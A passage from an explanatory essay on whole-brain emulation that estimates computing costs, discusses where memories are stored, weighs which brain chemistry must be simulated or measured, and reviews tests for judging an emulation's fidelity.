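Five compartments might be enough for many neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a review concluding that models with few compartments can perform most of the computations known to matter biologically, except possibly some nonlinear events in dendrites. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that accuracy declines gradually as modellers merge compartments, and that there is no established rule for when to stop.

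Synapses can also need less computation than a fixed time step suggests. Between spikes, the Tsodyks–Markram variables return to rest along a known curve, so a program only needs to update them when a spike arrives. At four spikes a second per synapse and ten operations per spike, 10¹⁵ synapses need 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS.

| Changed assumption | 2008 estimate (FLOPS) | New estimate (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
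| Synapses updated only when a spike arrives | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Five compartments per neuron, without synapses | 10²² | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| All metabolites updated once a second | 10²⁵ | 10²¹ |
| All proteins updated once a second | 10²⁶ | 10²² |

The last two rows cover only the added chemistry, so the total also includes the cost of the electrical model.

An emulation would need a separate grid to track neuromodulators that spread between cells. Simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite suggest that dopamine from one release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away and has a half-life of 100 milliseconds. A brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 × 10¹² cubes 10 micrometres wide. Tracking 200 neuromodulators in each cube, with 100 updates a second and 100 operations per update, would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom give the number of cubes as 1.4 × 10¹⁸, which is a million times too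 high and would be correct for cubes 0.1 micrometres wide.

Sandberg and Bostrom list a storage requirement of 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for an emulation with 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron. This is another error, because their stated assumptions of 10¹⁵ compartments with 14 one-byte numbers each give 1.12 × 10¹⁷ bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect figure as the top of the range.

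### Scaling up from a bacterium

The syn3A simulations offer a separate check on the most detailed levels, because they follow where molecules are inside a cell. The 2026 version needs 110 to 165 seconds on one graphics processor for each second in the life of a 0.034-femtolitre cell. A rough calculation scales this by volume to a 1.4-litre brain:

$$\frac{1.4\times10^{15}\ \text{fL}}{0.034\ \text{fL}}\approx4.1\times10^{16}$$

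$$4.1\times10^{16}\times(110\ \text{to}\ 165)\approx(4.5\ \text{to}\ 6.8)\times10^{18}\ \text{processors}$$

The 2022 version, which left out growth, gives just over 10¹⁸. Real-time simulation would therefore take about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ graphics processors. At 500 watts each, 5 × 10¹⁸ of them would use more than 10,000 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth.

Each processor in Colossus has a theoretical peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the simulation used only a thousandth of that, the total would be about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOPS, close to the 2008 estimate for an emulation that tracks the location of complexes. The agreement is partly luck, since neither figure is accurate to within a factor of ten. Scaling from the yeast galactose model gives about 10¹⁵ processors. Even that is far too many, so an emulation of a whole human brain would have to leave out the positions of most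 molecules.

### What specialists expect

Sandberg and Bostrom's report grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford with about a dozen specialists. In an informal poll, the consensus was that emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two others thought some elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least until researchers understood the basics. John Fiala, who proposed the original list of levels, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least a spiking network. He thought that fully capturing the effects of ion channels, changing proteins and second messengers (small molecules that relay signals inside a cell) would probably take level 6 or finer. These were the opinions of a small group interested in emulation, and no one had yet built a model to test them.

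Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended, said in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the resulting report was not really a roadmap. He thought it concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and did not address how to work out what an unknown piece of tissue does. Engineers call that problem system identification. They record the signals that enter and leave a component, then look for a function that converts the incoming signals into the outgoing ones. Ted Berger does this with patterns of spikes in his work on a prosthetic hippocampus.

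Koene has what he calls a hunch that an emulation will mix levels of detail. Spikes will be enough in many places, but others will need more detail, for example to distinguish types of receptor. This seems more sensible than choosing one level for the whole brain, since the systems in earlier sections needed different amounts of detail. But a function fitted to recorded signals might fail during a fever or after taking a drug, unless the recordings covered those conditions.

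Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that brain models pay too little attention to molecules. Chemical processes inside a neuron can compute, and hormones and neuromodulators can change how a network behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom report his suggestion that the brain may have as many as 10¹⁷ computing elements, one for each protein molecule, which would need 10²³ FLOPS. That protein count is far too low, since it gives each neuron only a million, fewer than an *E. coli* cell has. Counting molecules is also a poor way to measure computation. RapidCell, for example, reproduced much of the chemotaxis of *E. coli* with one differential equation and a few formulas. Thagard's stronger point is that chemistry can change the rules by which neurons respond, so a model must include those effects even if it leaves out the molecules.

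Zanichelli and colleagues say that the necessary level of detail is unresolved and that only experiments can settle it. They define a "minimal brain emulation", which needs an accurate connectome, neurons with compartments, interacting neuromodulators, and connections that can grow and disappear. This standard determines which models can be called emulations, and they say that meeting it would not make a model accurate. Their own computing scenarios leave out neuromodulation, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and long-term plasticity, so the models in them could not form new memories.

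### Where memories are stored

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on how the brain stores memories. About 70% agreed that it maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, but there was no clear consensus on which specific features or scales are critical.

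Survey respondents' median estimate of the chance that someone could extract long-term memories from a preserved brain's static structure was about 40%, but according to *How likely is brain preservation to work?*, the answers seem to cluster around 10% and 75%. Respondents who gave high estimates also tended to think that researchers could emulate a preserved brain without earlier recordings of its electrical activity. The survey measures opinion, but it shows that the role of synaptic connections is less settled than many accounts of memory suggest.

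Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. Gallistel (2020), in *The physical basis of memory*, argues that the brain stores information in molecules. He objects that neuroscientists still search for memory within a framework from John Locke, who wrote before anyone knew about information theory or genes.

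BrainFacts' *The Search for the Engram* describes an experiment that seems to support the view that molecules store what an animal has learned. Members of David Glanzman's laboratory trained a sea slug with mild shocks, then injected snippets of its genetic material into an untrained one. When touched with a probe the next day, the untrained slug held a defensive posture for more than 40 seconds, as if it had received the shocks itself. The injection may have transferred only a general sensitivity to touch, though. Transferring the memory of a particular place or event would be much better evidence.

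If Gallistel is right, even an accurate scan of connections and synapse sizes would miss the memories. To capture them, a scan would have to read the states of the relevant molecules in every neuron, which is a different task from simulating their reactions.

### Chemistry to run and chemistry to measure

An emulation has to simulate a chemical process if the process changes during the simulated period in a way that affects the neurons. An amount that stays nearly constant over that period can be measured once and held fixed. For example, the number of sodium channels in a neuron can be fixed in a simulation of a few minutes, but perhaps not in a simulation of a week.

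Rate constants are easier to collect in that they can be reused. The speed at which calcium leaves a sensor protein depends on the protein and its surroundings, so biologists can measure it in tissue samples and use the result for many brains. Koene thinks it less likely that anyone will have to map every protein throughout a brain, but he expects researchers to study the proteins thoroughly in representative samples to learn how measurable features determine a model's parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues see a similar role for molecular dynamics. A short simulation of a channel's atoms could help set the parameters of a neuron model, so the emulation itself would not have to simulate atoms.

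Molecular amounts that differ between synapses must be measured at each one. A structural scan may reveal some of them. Holler and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, recorded from synapses in mouse cortex, then imaged them with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. But Sandberg and Bostrom describe "silent" synapses, which have no AMPA receptors in their membrane yet look the same as others in such images. A scan may therefore have to detect the receptors as well. Expansion microscopy, which swells tissue in a gel so that a light microscope can show finer detail, has labelled about 20 proteins, far fewer than the estimated 1,400 kinds in the postsynaptic density.

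Using average values for the missing amounts could fail, since Prinz and colleagues' circuits worked only with particular combinations of channel and synapse strengths. In humans, modellers can't easily correct such errors with recordings. In one study that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a single probe recorded about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Researchers can activate chosen neurons with light in worms and flies, but they can't currently do this in people.

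Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel just to image the structure of one human brain within a decade. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) therefore names experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models.

Some of the brain's chemical state may not need to be measured or reproduced in an emulation. A scan of a dead brain would lose the calcium concentrations, the number of vesicles ready for release and the pattern of activity at that moment. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the emulation to have amnesia for the period just before the scan. They doubt the loss would be worse than that, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped.

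### How the purpose changes the answer

| Purpose | Chemistry to run | Chemistry to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of behaviour | vesicle supply, fast neuromodulators | synaptic strengths, channel amounts |
| New learning over days | plasticity, protein synthesis, growth and loss of synapses | rates and thresholds in each cell type |
| Response to a drug | the drug's target and the reactions it affects | binding rates, where the target is |
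| One person's memories | little more than for minutes of behaviour, if synapses store them | the features that store memories, throughout the brain |

An emulation that runs for only a few minutes could probably keep its long-term synaptic strengths fixed. By Sandberg and Bostrom's count, short-term changes in transmitter release would add one to three variables per synapse. The emulation might be able to hold a conversation, but it would not form a lasting memory of it. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a brain without synaptic change to a severely confused person who cannot form new memories.

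An emulation that learns needs a model of plasticity at every synapse, but the model could be small. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a count of about 200 kinds of molecule involved in plasticity, many of which may be backups for a few core functions. They think a handful of variables per synapse could account for most observed effects. HillTau's 31-parameter model of protein synthesis takes about half a microsecond to simulate one second. Running a model of that size at 10¹⁵ synapses in real time would take 500 million processor cores. At two billion operations per core per second, that is about 10¹⁸ FLOPS, a hundred-millionth of the 2008 estimate for proteins. It is not known whether such a small model would still learn correctly after days of experience.

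A short test would not show whether an emulation can leave out this chemistry. Mice without PKMζ and PKCι/λ learned within a session but forgot by the next day, so an emulation without the equivalent chemistry could pass a memory test at first and fail it a day later. Other processes matter only over longer periods. Dendritic spines can appear or vanish within hours to days, while new neurons take more than a week to develop. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could ignore the new neurons.

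Keeping old memories may be easier for a computer than for a brain. A synapse has to preserve its strength while its molecules break down, but a number in computer memory stays the same until the program changes it. An emulation that only has to retain memories could therefore leave out the chemistry that maintains synaptic strength. It would need some of that chemistry to reproduce how a person forgets or to predict the effect of a drug such as ζ-stat.

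To simulate a drug's effects, an emulation would need chemical detail in the particular pathways involved. Simulating lidocaine would mainly require changing the model's sodium channels. An antidepressant that takes weeks to work is harder to simulate, because the model would also need the slow changes that occur after the drug binds to its target, possibly including changes in gene expression. If a drug's target is unknown, nobody can say in advance which pathway to include.

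Most of the difficulty in reproducing one person's memories is in measuring that person's brain. A model with typical human wiring might learn normally, but it would not have any particular person's memories. Linssen and Koene warn that synapses missed during the reconstruction of a scan could erase or distort existing memories. How many errors a memory can survive depends on how many synapses it is spread across, and that number is unknown for human memories.

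### Finding out how much detail is enough

Sandberg and Bostrom propose modelling the same tissue at several resolutions. Researchers would start with the most detailed model they could run, remove one kind of detail at a time and see when its behaviour changes noticeably. Any detail that made no difference could stay out of larger models.

This is feasible for short periods. The particle model of a hippocampal bouton ran 24,000 times slower than real time. If each bouton needs one processor core, simulating 1,000 of them for ten seconds would take about 67,000 core-hours. Simulating an hour of learning would take 24 million core-hours, even without the receiving side of the synapses. The processes whose importance is least certain therefore also need the most computing to test this way.

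Yazan Billeh and colleagues made such a comparison in 2020, using a model of the mouse's visual cortex. They built one version with branching neurons and another with point neurons, and gave both the same connections. The two produced similar firing rates, which suggests that the branches were unimportant for that measurement. But the modellers had tuned both networks to recordings, and tuning can hide the effect of missing detail. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the model's pattern of electrical currents disagreed with recordings in later work. The match improved after researchers adjusted the connections and added feedback from other areas. Firing rates alone had not revealed the problem. Both versions may also omit the same reaction, so the detailed one needs its own tests against living tissue, for example with drugs or at different temperatures.

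Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, runs a Brain Emulation Challenge that tests the reconstruction step separately. The challenge generates artificial brains whose wiring and function are fully known, along with the data a scan of them would produce. Researchers try to recover the original brain from the data, then check their result against it to find their errors. A method that fails on an artificial brain is unlikely to work on a real one. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on a real brain, because the artificial brain contains only the chemistry its designers included.

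A stricter test would be to read a memory from a real brain. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*, Middlebrooks discussed with five specialists whether anyone could decode a "nontrivial" memory from a static connectome. Researchers could train some animals to prefer one odour and others to prefer another, scan their brains, and have a second team try to identify each animal's training from the scans. Success would show that the wiring holds at least that much of the memory. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be present in a form that nobody yet knows how to read.

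For a complete human emulation, Linssen and Koene recommend functional tests. Some would compare the network's firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and how closely neurons fire together with recordings. These tests can catch numerical errors as well as missing biology. For instance, too long a time step can make simulated neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. Other tests would measure memory, planning, language and movement, and include questions about events that only the original person would know. The emulation's profile should match the person's, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

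Such tests could also detect missing chemistry. One common variant of the gene *COMT* affects how quickly an enzyme breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, and studies have linked it to differences in working memory. An emulation that cleared dopamine at the wrong rate might therefore score differently from the original person when asked to remember a sequence of letters. Many other genes have much smaller effects, too small to identify from one person's test results, but several small errors could add up to a noticeable difference.

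Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreed set of tests or passing score, and they regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. They suggest testing immediately after the emulation starts, before life in a computer has changed the person's goals and personality. This would make the comparison with the original cleaner but would miss errors in slow processes such as protein synthesis. To catch those errors, the emulation would need to repeat the tests after a night's sleep, a week of learning and a dose of a drug whose effect on the original person was known.
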